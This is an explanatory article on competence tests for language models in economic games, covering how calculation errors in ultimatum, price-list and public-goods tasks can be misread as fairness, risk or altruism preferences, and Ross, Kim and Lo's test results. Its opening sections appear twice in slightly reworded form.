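# Competence tests for language models in economic games: checking that a model can work out payoffs before reading its choices as preferences

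## What a choice in a game is taken to show, and why researchers test competence first

A competence test checks whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has an ability that an economic game requires. Researchers run the test before they interpret the model's choices in that game. The games come from experimental economics, where people divide a sum of money with a stranger, choose between gambles, or decide whether to wait for a larger amount. Economists treat these choices as measures of fairness, risk aversion or impatience, and many researchers now give language models the same tasks and interpret the answers the same way. This interpretation assumes that the player knows what each option pays, which is usually a safe assumption for an adult human playing for $10 but may not be for a language model.

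Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the ultimatum game with human subjects in 1982. One player, the proposer, has $10 and offers some of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose a model plays the responder and refuses an offer of $3.

The refusal may express a dislike of unfairness. The model gives up $3 so that the proposer doesn't get $7, and people in experiments often do the same. But the model may also have got the sum wrong and concluded, for example, that accepting would leave it with nothing. It would then have seen no loss in refusing, and fairness need not have played any part. The one-word answer is the same in both cases. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between AI agents, notes that several studies have found models refusing low offers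 unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers. It also repeats the question, raised by the economist John Horton's work in 2023, of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

### How economists get from a choice to a preference

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a function for each player that evaluates every combination of strategies. The ultimatum game fits this definition. A choice between $920 now and $1,000 in a month has only one player, but experimenters call such tasks games too, and the same problem of interpretation arises.

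A payoff is what a player receives from a given combination of choices and chance. For example, the responder receives $3 for accepting and nothing for refusing. Game theorists often use the word to mean the value the player places on the result, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from the material prize. A competence test, however, concerns the prize itself. When the result depends on chance, the corresponding quantity is the expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of $50 has an expected value of $5.

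The player's evaluation goes into a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that outcomes the player prefers get higher numbers. For the ultimatum game many researchers use one that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Write *x* for the money the player gets and *y* for the money the other player gets. Then

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The first term represents self-interest. The second subtracts an amount that depends on α, the envy parameter, when the other player is ahead, and the third subtracts an amount that depends on β, the guilt parameter, when the player itself is ahead. Both are preference parameters, which are numbers that researchers fit to choices and that are meant to measure an attitude.

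Researchers can use this function to estimate a player's envy, α, from the offers the player accepts and refuses. Accepting $3 out of $10 leaves the other player $4 ahead, so accepting is worth 3 − 4α, while refusing is worth 0. A player who refuses must therefore have an α of at least 0.75. If the same player accepts $4, where the gap is only $2, then 4 − 2α must be at least 0, so α is at most 2. The player's α is therefore between 0.75 and 2, and testing offers between $3 and $4 would narrow the range further.

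Neither people nor models give the same answer every time, so researchers often add a random term to the utility and look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They had freely downloadable models divide a pot of money and fitted the Fehr–Schmidt parameters to the offers. By this estimate, most of the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are.

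Reading a model's choices in a game as preferences relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that an agent's utility function can be inferred from its choices. Cook and colleagues state the usual condition that the choices must satisfy certain axioms of rationality and consistency. This condition does not rule out mistakes about the payoffs. A model that always believes the responder gets nothing may refuse every offer, and its choices would still be consistent.

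The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a stricter statement of what the inference needs. It defines an economically rational player as one that can rank outcomes, "calculate paths to outcomes" (recognise which actions lead to which results, and how probably), and select the actions that yield the outcomes it most prefers. An economist who fits α to a refusal is estimating how the player ranks outcomes, and has to assume that the player calculates and selects correctly. If the calculation is faulty, the fitting procedure still adjusts α and β to match the choice, because it has nothing else to adjust. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that a researcher who assumes that a model perfectly maximises some utility function risks attributing its reasoning errors to its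 preferences.

On one view, it doesn't matter whether a model can work out the payoffs. Following Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, many economists use "utility" for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, and make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. In this sense, a model that consistently miscalculates has an unusual utility function and isn't making an error. I think this position is coherent, but it gives up most of what researchers want to learn from studying language models.

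## What a choice in a game is taken to show, and why researchers test competence first

Before researchers interpret a language model's choices in an economic game, they can run a competence test, which checks that the model has an ability the game requires. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The games come from experimental economics, where people divide a sum of money with a stranger, choose between gambles, or decide whether to wait for a larger amount. Economists treat these choices as measures of fairness, risk aversion or impatience, and many researchers now give models the same tasks and interpret their answers the same way. This assumes that the player knows what each option pays, which is usually a safe assumption for an adult human playing for $10 but may not be for a language model.

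Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the ultimatum game with human subjects in 1982. One player, the proposer, has, say, $10 and offers some of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. A model playing the responder might be offered $3 and refuse it.

The model may have refused because it dislikes unfairness, giving up $3 so that the proposer doesn't get $7, as people in experiments often do. But it may instead have got the sum wrong and concluded, say, that accepting would leave it with nothing. It would then have had nothing to lose by refusing, as far as it could tell, whether or not it cared about fairness. Its one-word answer would be the same in either case. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between AI agents, notes that several studies have found models refusing low offers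 unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers. It also asks, as John Horton's work did in 2023, what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

### How economists get from a choice to a preference

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a function for each player that evaluates every combination of strategies. The ultimatum game fits this definition, but a choice between $920 now and $1,000 in a month does not, because only one player chooses. Experimenters call such tasks games too, and the same problem of interpretation comes up in them.

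A payoff is what a player receives from a given combination of choices and chance. For example, the responder who accepts receives $3, and the one who refuses receives nothing. Game theorists often use the word for the value that the player places on the result, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from the material prize. But a competence test concerns the prize. When chance is involved, the corresponding quantity is the expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of $50 has an expected value of $5.

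The player's evaluation goes into a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that outcomes the player prefers get higher numbers. A common choice for the ultimatum game is the function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Write *x* for the money the player gets and *y* for the money the other player gets. Then

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

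The first term represents self-interest. The second subtracts from it when the other player is ahead, and the third when the player itself is ahead. The sizes of these deductions depend on the envy parameter α and the guilt parameter β, respectively. Both are preference parameters, which are numbers that researchers fit to choices to measure an attitude.

Researchers can use this function to estimate a player's envy, α, from the offers the player accepts and refuses. Accepting $3 out of $10 leaves the other player $4 ahead, so accepting is worth 3 − 4α, while refusing is worth 0. A player who refuses must therefore have an α of at least 0.75. If the same player accepts $4, where the gap is only $2, then 4 − 2α must be at least 0, so α is at most 2. The player's α is therefore between 0.75 and 2, and testing offers between $3 and $4 would narrow that range.

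People and models don't always make the same choice when given the same options, so researchers often add a random term to the utility and look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) did this with models that anyone can download in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They had the models divide a pot of money and fitted the Fehr–Schmidt parameters to the offers. For most of the models, the fitted parameters indicated a stronger aversion to inequality than people typically show.

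Reading choices as preferences depends on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that an observer can infer an agent's utility function from its choices. Cook and colleagues state the usual condition that the choices must satisfy certain axioms of rationality and consistency. But a model can make consistent choices while being wrong about the payoffs. For example, a model that always believes the responder gets nothing may consistently refuse every offer.

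The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, "calculate paths to outcomes" (recognise which actions lead to which results, and how probably), and select the actions that yield the outcomes it most prefers. An economist who fits α to a refusal is inferring the ranking and has to assume that the player can do the other two. The fit can't detect a miscalculation, because it adjusts only α and β. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) similarly warn, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, that a researcher who assumes a model perfectly maximises some utility function risks mistaking its reasoning errors for preferences.

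Researchers who study language models in economic games label a fitted number "envy" or "impatience", compare it with the human figure, and hope that it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. If the number reflects a misread rule, it could vanish as soon as a prompt spelled out the payoffs. Such predictions are already difficult. Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from standard economic questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how models behaved in three cooperation games. Competence tests would be unnecessary under the definition of "utility" that many economists use, following Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. They use the word for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, and make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. By that definition, a model that consistently miscalculates has an unusual utility function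 and is not making an error. The definition is coherent, but adopting it means giving up most of what studies of language models are trying to learn.

### The study that supplied the term

The term "competence test" and the procedure that goes with it come from *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), which examined whether language models share human biases about fairness, risk and delay. The study used three tasks: the ultimatum game, a gambling game in which the model compares a gamble with a list of sure amounts, and a waiting game in which the model chooses between money now and $1,000 later.

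Researchers test competence first and exclude a model that fails from the analysis of that game. If a model passes, they examine its behaviour, including how much its choices vary within and between settings. They then fit a utility function and check how closely it matches the choices. Each function comes from earlier work on people, so that they can compare the model's parameters with human ones. For the ultimatum game, they use the Fehr–Schmidt function above. For the gambling game, they use a function by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that allows for distorted probabilities and for losses that weigh more than gains. For the waiting game, they use a function in which money loses value with delay.

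"First" describes the order of interpretation more than the order of data collection. In the gambling and waiting games, the test uses the same kind of answers as the later fit. Ross and colleagues added to the prompt only in the ultimatum game, where an extra field asks the model to write out its calculation. That test checks whether the model can say what each player would receive. The gambling test checks whether the model's acceptances and refusals within a single answer are consistent with each other. The waiting test checks whether the model values money steadily less as the delay grows and always prefers some money to none.

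They tested nine models, five commercial ones and four with downloadable weights, and put each prompt to a model 100 separate times at temperature 1. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each successive word. At 0 the model gives its likeliest answer again and again, while at 1 repeated runs show the spread of answers it is disposed to give. A responder's attitude to a given offer thus becomes a frequency, and Ross and colleagues took the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half the time as the point where it switches from refusing to accepting. (They also tried temperature 0, with ten runs per prompt, and saw no significant shift in any model's strategy.)

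To pass in the ultimatum and gambling games, a model had to give valid answers more than 80% of the time. This threshold is lenient, because a model can give invalid answers almost one time in five and still have its choices read as preferences. The waiting game had no percentage threshold. A model only had to meet the two conditions, one on delay and one on choosing between some money and none.

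| Model | Ultimatum game | Gambling game | Waiting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | pass | fail | fail |
| GPT-4 | pass | pass | pass |
| GPT-4 Turbo | pass | pass | pass |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | pass | fail | pass |
| Claude 2.1 | pass | fail | fail |
| LLaMa 2 7B | fail | fail | fail |
| LLaMa 2 13B | pass | fail | fail |
| LLaMa 2 70B | fail | fail | fail |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | fail | fail | fail |
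| **Models passing** | **6 of 9** | **2 of 9** | **3 of 9** |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the competence tests for all three games. Of the 27 pairings of a model with a game, 16 failed, so without the tests more than half of the fitted parameters would have described models that could not do what the game requires. The tests also left a small sample, since everything the study reports about risk and loss comes from two models by one company. Ross and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions about language models as a class when a model such as Claude 2.1 passes in one game and fails in another.

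The table covers models from 2023 and early 2024 that have long since been superseded, so its value now lies in the method. The results also need to be read with some care. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMa passed the ultimatum test and the 70-billion-parameter one failed it, which is the opposite of what their sizes alone would suggest. The researchers also ran the four downloadable models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may have made them less accurate.

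### What the authors concede

Ross and colleagues designed each test to check one fundamental piece of reasoning. They acknowledge that the tests do not cover everything a game demands, and that a model may pass without understanding the game. LLaMa 2 13B is a likely example from their results. It passed the ultimatum test and then, as responder, rejected every offer. Fitting its choices gave an envy parameter, α, so large that they left it off the chart. But envy in the Fehr–Schmidt sense cannot explain why it rejected even splits. At an even split neither player is ahead, so both deductions for inequality are zero and accepting is better than refusing however large α is.

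What a pass shows about a model depends on which abilities the test covers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a competence test, which it calls a "validity gate", before interpreting how models played a simulated race between AI developers. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly 16.7% of the time, so it would have passed a test that covered only the rules.

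Ross and colleagues also concede that they could not rule out that a model was repeating answers from the original studies, since models train on decades of published papers about the ultimatum game and its relatives. They changed the wording of the original experiments and hoped that the competence tests would help too. But a competence test gives little protection here, because a model can calculate both players' shares correctly and still refuse $3 only because people in the published studies did. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) raise the related possibility that generous play in a cooperation game is a default response to the prompt, or a learned habit of settling on the obvious split, rather than evidence of a stable preference for cooperation.

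Cook and colleagues found traces of such recall in the explanations that models gave for their offers. Their main task was a version of the dictator game in which the first player keeps the whole pot if the second refuses, so a refusal can't hurt the first player. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, nonetheless justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, but not in the game Phi 4 was playing. The stated reason may not have caused the choice, but if it did, the model had mistaken one game for another, and its offer still enters the fit as aversion to inequality.

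## How calculation errors come to look like preferences

Besides preferences and calculation, a choice depends on what the player expects others to do and on noise, which is random variation in the player's answers to the same question. A model playing the proposer in the ultimatum game may offer $6 of the $10 because it expects the responder to refuse anything lower. At temperature 1, a $6 offer may also be an unusual sample from a model that mostly offers $4.

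An analyst who fits only preferences to that offer attributes everything else that shaped it, including calculation errors, to preferences. This does little harm if the errors cancel out over many choices, but they do so only if they are as likely to push a choice one way as the other. Many economic games put the payoff-maximising answer near one end of the range of possible answers, so there is more room for error in one direction than the other.

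### A price list answered with mistakes

A price list is a series of choices in which one option improves step by step while the other stays fixed or changes more slowly. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury designed the best-known list for measuring attitudes to risk. The version in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) has ten rows, each offering a choice between a safe gamble, which pays $21 or $16, and a risky gamble, which pays $38.50 or $1. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The table below gives the expected values. Its final column is for a redesigned list in which the risky gamble's top prize is only $29.

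| Chance of the higher prize | Safe gamble | Risky gamble, top prize $38.50 | Risky gamble, top prize $29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16.50 | $4.75 | $3.80 |
| 20% | $17.00 | $8.50 | $6.60 |
| 30% | $17.50 | $12.25 | $9.40 |
| 40% | $18.00 | $16.00 | $12.20 |
| 50% | $18.50 | $19.75 | $15.00 |
| 60% | $19.00 | $23.50 | $17.80 |
| 70% | $19.50 | $27.25 | $20.60 |
| 80% | $20.00 | $31.00 | $23.40 |
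| 90% | $20.50 | $34.75 | $26.20 |
| 100% | $21.00 | $38.50 | $29.00 |

A risk-neutral chooser values a gamble at its expected value. With the $38.50 prize, such a chooser takes the safe gamble in the first four rows and the risky one from the fifth row on. The row where a chooser changes gambles is called the switching point. Economists count the safe choices and read more than four as risk aversion and fewer than four as risk seeking.

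Now suppose that the chooser is still risk neutral but answers each row wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the other rows. It takes the safe gamble with probability 1 − *e* in each of the first four rows, and with probability *e* in each of the other six. The expected number of safe choices is therefore

4(1 − *e*) + 6*e* = 4 + 2*e*

If the chooser gets a quarter of the rows wrong, it makes 4.5 safe choices on average. If it flips a coin in every row, *e* is 0.5 and the average is 5. Either way it looks risk averse, because it can err towards safety in six rows but towards risk in only four.

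Economists often convert the number of safe choices into a parameter *r*, using the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where an *r* of zero means risk neutrality and a higher *r* means more risk aversion. Five safe choices in this list correspond to an *r* between roughly 0.11 and 0.37, so a model that chooses by coin flip will, on average, look mildly risk averse. Running the model more times doesn't remove this bias and, if anything, makes it more misleading. With *e* at 0.25, the average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.14. The expected average of 4.5 is then more than three standard errors above the risk-neutral count of 4, and the researcher would report statistically significant risk aversion in a model that has none.

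With the redesigned list, errors make a risk-neutral chooser look risk seeking instead. The top prize is $29, and the risky gamble has the higher expected payoff only from the seventh row, so a risk-neutral chooser makes six safe choices. With errors, the expected number is 6(1 − *e*) + 4*e*, or 6 − 2*e*. Coin-flipping still yields five safe choices on average, which is now below the risk-neutral number. More generally, a chooser who would make *n* safe choices without errors makes an average of *n* + (10 − 2*n*)*e* with them, so errors move the expected count towards five.

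A coin-flipper will usually switch back and forth between the two gambles, which a consistency check can catch. A chooser who picks one of the eleven possible switching points at random shows the same bias, averaging five safe choices, but passes the check because it never switches back.

Errors can also be systematic. Suppose a model ignores the probabilities and compares the plain averages of the prizes. In the original list it compares $18.50 with $19.75 and takes the risky gamble in all ten rows, which looks like an extreme love of risk. In the redesigned list it compares $18.50 with $15 and takes the safe gamble in every row, even the last, where it turns down a certain $29 for a certain $21. The same misreading therefore looks like opposite attitudes to risk in the two lists, and averaging over runs would not expose it because the model makes the same mistake each time.

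This list can give a wrong estimate of a person's attitude to risk even when they make no mistakes, so miscalculation is only one of several possible causes. Of the 72 people Goeree and García-Pola tested, 69.4% made five or more safe choices, which the list treats as risk aversion. In a second task that assumed no particular formula for utility, only 29.6% of choices fitted risk aversion. Goeree and García-Pola ruled out random answering in the second task and attribute the gap to the utility formula assumed in the first.

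### Random giving looks generous

The bias is at its worst when errors can go in only one direction. In a public goods game, each of *N* players receives an endowment *y* and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. Capraro, Smyth and colleagues (2014), in *Benevolent Characteristics Promote Cooperative Behaviour Among Humans*, write the payoff of player *i*, who contributes *x*ᵢ, as

*y* − *x*ᵢ + α(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)

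Here α is each player's return on each unit in the pool (not the envy parameter of the previous section) and lies between 1/*N* and 1. Because α is less than 1, players get back only part of each unit they contribute, so a player who wants only money should contribute nothing. Every contribution still raises the group's total payoff, because α is greater than 1/*N*.

A player who picks a contribution at random, with every amount equally likely, gives half the endowment on average. People who play this game for several rounds also tend to start by giving about half, so a researcher who looked only at the average could mistake random play for ordinary human generosity.

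With five players and an α of 0.5, contributing a token worth one cent costs the giver half a cent and gives the other four players two cents in total. A player who understands this and still contributes must value a cent for another player at least as much as a quarter of a cent for themselves. An analyst who assumes that players understand the payoffs would attribute at least that much altruism to a player who contributes at random.

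These numbers are from the experiment in Andreoni's (1995) *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, which set out to measure how much human giving is kindness and how much is confusion. Andreoni recruited 120 people from economics classes, 40 for each of three conditions. They played ten rounds with 60 tokens in each, and the groups changed every round.

The Regular condition was the ordinary game. In the Rank condition, a subject's cash depended only on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing could not make the group richer, and it lowered the contributor's rank, so Andreoni took any contributions as a sign of confusion. In the third condition, RegRank, subjects saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings. This let Andreoni separate the effect of knowing one's rank from the effect of being paid by it.

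Subjects contributed 44.1% of their tokens in the Regular condition, 22.8% in RegRank and 12.6% in Rank. Andreoni measured cooperation by the number of people who gave anything, and attributed an average of 43% of it in the Regular game to kindness and 33% to confusion. He could not assign the rest. Roughly half of the cooperation was kindness and half was confusion.

Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round but only 14% in the tenth. The first round is probably the better comparison for language models. When Ross and colleagues gave a model the same prompt 100 separate times, each run was a first round, without the practice that cleared up most of the students' confusion.

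Paying people by rank complicates the instructions, which may itself confuse people, and it counts any remaining altruism as confusion. For example, one of Andreoni's subjects understood the game and gave everything away in later rounds to let others have a chance.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, found a simpler way to remove kindness as a motive. They had 20 students play in groups of four, and another 32 play with three computers each, so that no other person in the group could benefit from their generosity. These 32 students knew that their partners were machines, and before each decision they learned how much the machines would contribute that round.

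The students who played with computers still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% among those who played with people. If confusion was equally common in both conditions, it accounted for 54% of giving in the ordinary game. Contributions to the computers' pool fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, which again suggests that people were learning how the game worked. The 54% may be too high, because some students may have given tokens to save the experimenters money, or too low, because the computer version may have been easier to understand. Andreoni's design probably overstates confusion and Houser and Kurzban's probably understates it, so it is reassuring that both estimates are about half.

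Confusion may also explain why people in public goods games often give more when others give more, a pattern economists usually attribute to reciprocity. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* cites two studies, from 2010 and 2016, in which people played against computers and nobody else gained from their contributions. The results suggested that confusion could cause this pattern.

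Comprehension questions identify confused players more directly. In *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making*, Capraro and Cococcioni recruited 949 people in India through an online labour market. They gave each person $0.20 and let them transfer any part of it to a partner, who would receive double that amount. Afterwards they asked four questions about which choices would earn the most for each player.

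Only 449 people answered all four correctly. They had transferred about 28% of their money. Those who failed had transferred about 47% and, according to Capraro and Cococcioni, "played essentially at random". Including everyone would have raised the average transfer to about 38% and made the sample look a third more generous.

An average close to half doesn't prove random play, since some of those who failed may have wanted to split the money evenly. But their answers to the questions suggest guessing. When Capraro and Cococcioni asked participants which transfer would earn them the most money, about 60% of the answers from those who failed were spread equally over nothing (the right answer), half and everything. The researchers also estimated that a confused person had at most a 6% chance of passing all four questions by luck, so the group that passed probably included few confused people.

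### Differences in ability that look like differences in taste

When some players make more mistakes than others, they can appear to have different preferences even if they don't. Several studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016), Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that the price lists had produced this result, and tested this by giving two different lists to a large sample of Danish adults.

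In the first list, a risk-neutral person makes two safe choices out of ten. In their working paper, Andersson and colleagues define *e* as the chance that a person stops calculating and picks at random. Random picking gives five safe choices on average, so the expected number is 2 + 3*e*, and errors make people look more risk averse than they are. In the second list, a risk-neutral person makes five safe choices, so errors don't change the average. But most people are somewhat risk averse and would make more than five safe choices without errors, so errors lower their number.

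If ability affects only how often people make mistakes, people with higher ability should look less risk averse than others in the first list and more risk averse in the second. Andersson and colleagues found this pattern. They measured ability by how many of 20 pattern puzzles a person solved. The correlation between ability and safe choices was −0.07 among 1,756 people in the first experiment and +0.11 among 1,142 people in the second. Among the 905 people they could include from both experiments, it went from −0.12 to +0.08.

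These correlations are small, but a real link between ability and taste for risk should not change direction from one list to another. When the researchers estimated error rates along with preferences, ability predicted how noisy people's choices were but was not significantly related to risk aversion.

If a small language model makes more calculation errors than a large one, the two will seem to have different attitudes to risk even if their attitudes are the same. Which looks more cautious will depend on the list the researcher uses. These errors alone could make a chart of risk aversion against model size slope up or down.

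The constant error rate in these examples is a simplification, because some comparisons are harder than others. Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that a choice is difficult when each option is better in some respects and worse in others. Their subjects were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when the hardest problems were repeated than when the easiest were. When people use a price list to value an option that is hard to compare with money, their answers shift towards the middle of the list.

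According to Shubatt and Yang, this drift can make people appear to overweight small probabilities. It can also make them appear to discount hyperbolically, meaning that they seem especially impatient about delays that begin soon. Both patterns reversed when Shubatt and Yang turned the task around. Instead of asking how much money a gamble was worth, for instance, they asked what chance of winning would make the gamble as good as a given sum. Stable distortions in taste should not reverse this way.

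O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that a person with stable preferences can still produce such reversals when researchers use two methods with different amounts of noise. They re-examined several hundred experiments in which people seemed more cautious when choosing between gambles than when pricing them. For 80–90% of the experiments, they could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were stable. With more detailed data on individuals and stronger assumptions about noise, they rejected it in about 80% of 84 groups of observations, so the conclusion depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about noise.

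### The dispute over Oprea's mirrors

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) argues that many of the classic findings about human attitudes to risk reflect mistakes rather than preferences. The findings in question are patterns that Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes. People tend to pay more than the expected value for an unlikely gain and less than the expected value for a likely one, and the reverse holds for losses. They also give losses more weight than gains. Ross and colleagues' utility function for the gambling game allows for all of this, so Oprea's argument affects what its parameters mean even when researchers fit it to people.

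Oprea showed subjects sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, a subject received the contents of one box picked at random, a 90% chance of $25. Under the "mirror" rule, the subject received the average amount per box, which is $22.50 for certain.

Subjects valued both versions using price lists. The value of the lottery is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person considers as good as the gamble, and it can reasonably differ from $22.50 if the person likes or dislikes risk. But the mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at something other than $22.50 is making a mistake.

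The 184 subjects in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. The pattern for likely and unlikely gains and losses was about 97% as strong in mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. Subjects whose valuations were further from expected value in lotteries also tended to be further from it in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. If the classic patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, subjects would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Oprea concludes that the patterns arise mostly because something with many parts is hard to value, so people use rough shortcuts. Simple arithmetic slips do not seem to be the cause, since further tests with easier numbers supported the same conclusion.

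Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute Oprea's results to the instructions. They found that 75% of his subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's subjects valued a plainly worse prospect more highly, such as 10% of $25 over 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Simonsohn also explains how confusion could produce answers that look like prospect theory. Random answers on a scale from $0 to $25 average $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 (worth $2.50) and far too low for a 90% chance (worth $22.50). This is the same bias as in price lists, except that it affects dollar values instead of safe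 choices.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the critics' result depends on using the median. Mean valuations of mirrors still show the classic patterns among subjects who made no comprehension errors.

Both sides can be right, because if most careful subjects value a mirror correctly and a minority get it wrong, the median will be correct and the mean will not. Near the ends of the scale, the minority's errors will mostly run in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Experiments without a price list should help, because random choices between two options do not create the same bias, but their results so far conflict. Oprea cites one in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, while Data Colada describes another, by George Wu, that found large differences.

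It is therefore still unclear how much of the older evidence for prospect theory reflects mistakes. Simonsohn reports that he and Oprea agree that errors can look just like the effect a researcher hopes to find, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to this. The mirror is useful whoever is right, because a model's attitude to risk cannot explain why it misprices a sum it would receive for certain.

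### An early case with language models

As early as 2023, Fan, Chen and colleagues saw a calculation failure of this kind in a language model. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory*, they gave three OpenAI models a simple version of the dictator game, in which the model chose between two ways of dividing money with a recipient who had no say. The prompt also told the model whether to aim for equality, the largest total, the most for itself, or the most for the recipient. Because the researchers had assigned the preference, they could tell when a choice was an error.

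All three models chose correctly every time when the prompt assigned equality or self-interest. When it assigned altruism, GPT-3 chose correctly once in 30 attempts, GPT-3.5 24 times and GPT-4 all 30 times. Fan and colleagues then looked at the models' explanations in one of the altruism games. GPT-3 had mixed up the numbers, which it never did under the two common preferences, equality and self-interest. GPT-3.5 had wrongly assumed that the option with the larger total was also better for the recipient.

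This was a single example, and it rests on the models' stated reasons. Still, the scores alone show that GPT-3's ability to pick the right option depended on which preference it was told to follow. A researcher who had tested it only with self-interest would have judged it competent, and after assigning it altruism might have concluded that it resisted being generous. A competence test is therefore safer when it uses the same instructions and assigned role as the game.

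## Testing whether the model knows who gets what in bargaining and cooperation games

Working out the payoffs in the ultimatum game takes only one subtraction. A proposer with $10 who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could do this by comparing the amounts it wrote in an extra "Calculation" field with the offer or decision in the same answer. If a proposer offered $4 and wrote that it would keep $4, they counted the answer as invalid.

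The responder writes its calculation before accepting or refusing, while the proposer calculates after making its offer. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the responder can use its calculation when deciding, but the proposer has already chosen. A proposer that passes can work out what an offer means, but may not have done so before making it. For the responder, the calculation field prompts the calculation as well as testing it, so a model that passes might skip the calculation in a version of the game without the field.

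LLaMa 2 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct failed the competence test in both roles. LLaMa 2 70B failed only as proposer, but that was enough to exclude it from the analysis. A researcher studying only refusals could have kept it.

Researchers can also do the subtraction for the model. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the prompt states how many of the 100 tokens the responder will receive if it accepts and how many the proposer will keep. Subtraction errors then can't affect the choice, although a model could still confuse its own amount with the other player's.

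### From refused offers to an envy parameter

In the Fehr–Schmidt function, α multiplies the amount by which a player is behind and β the amount by which it is ahead. Let *P* be the pool and *s* the offer. A responder who accepts less than half the pool gets *s*, and the proposer gets *P* − *s*, which is *P* − 2*s* more. Accepting is therefore worth

*s* − α(*P* − 2*s*)

and refusing is worth 0. The responder finds the two equally good when

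α = *s* / (*P* − 2*s*)

Ross and colleagues estimated each model's envy by putting its switching point, the smallest offer it accepted more than half the time, into this formula. With a pool of $10, switching points of $1, $2, $3 and $4 give envy parameters of 0.125, 0.33, 0.75 and 2. At $5 the denominator is zero, so the parameter is undefined.

These steps are coarse. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a later study with a very similar design, gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical human range for α, and only the $3 switching point produces a value in that range. The formula also returns the highest α that fits the choices. For the responder in the opening section, who refused $3 and accepted $4, it gives an α of 2, although the true value could be as low as 0.75.

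Suppose a responder is envious, with an α of 1, but swaps the two shares, so that it reads an offer of $3 as giving it $7. If it had the shares the right way round, it would refuse $3 and accept $4. With the shares swapped, it accepts any real offer of $6 or less, because it calculates its own share as at least $4. The smallest offer it accepts is then $0, so the formula gives an α of zero and the results wrongly show a model with no envy.

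This model would also refuse offers of $7 or more, which should make a researcher suspicious, but the formula uses only the lowest offer accepted. Ross and colleagues found that most of the models they analysed had lower envy parameters than people, and described these models as more economically rational in accepting low offers. Their test for swapped shares matters because that mistake could have produced the same result.

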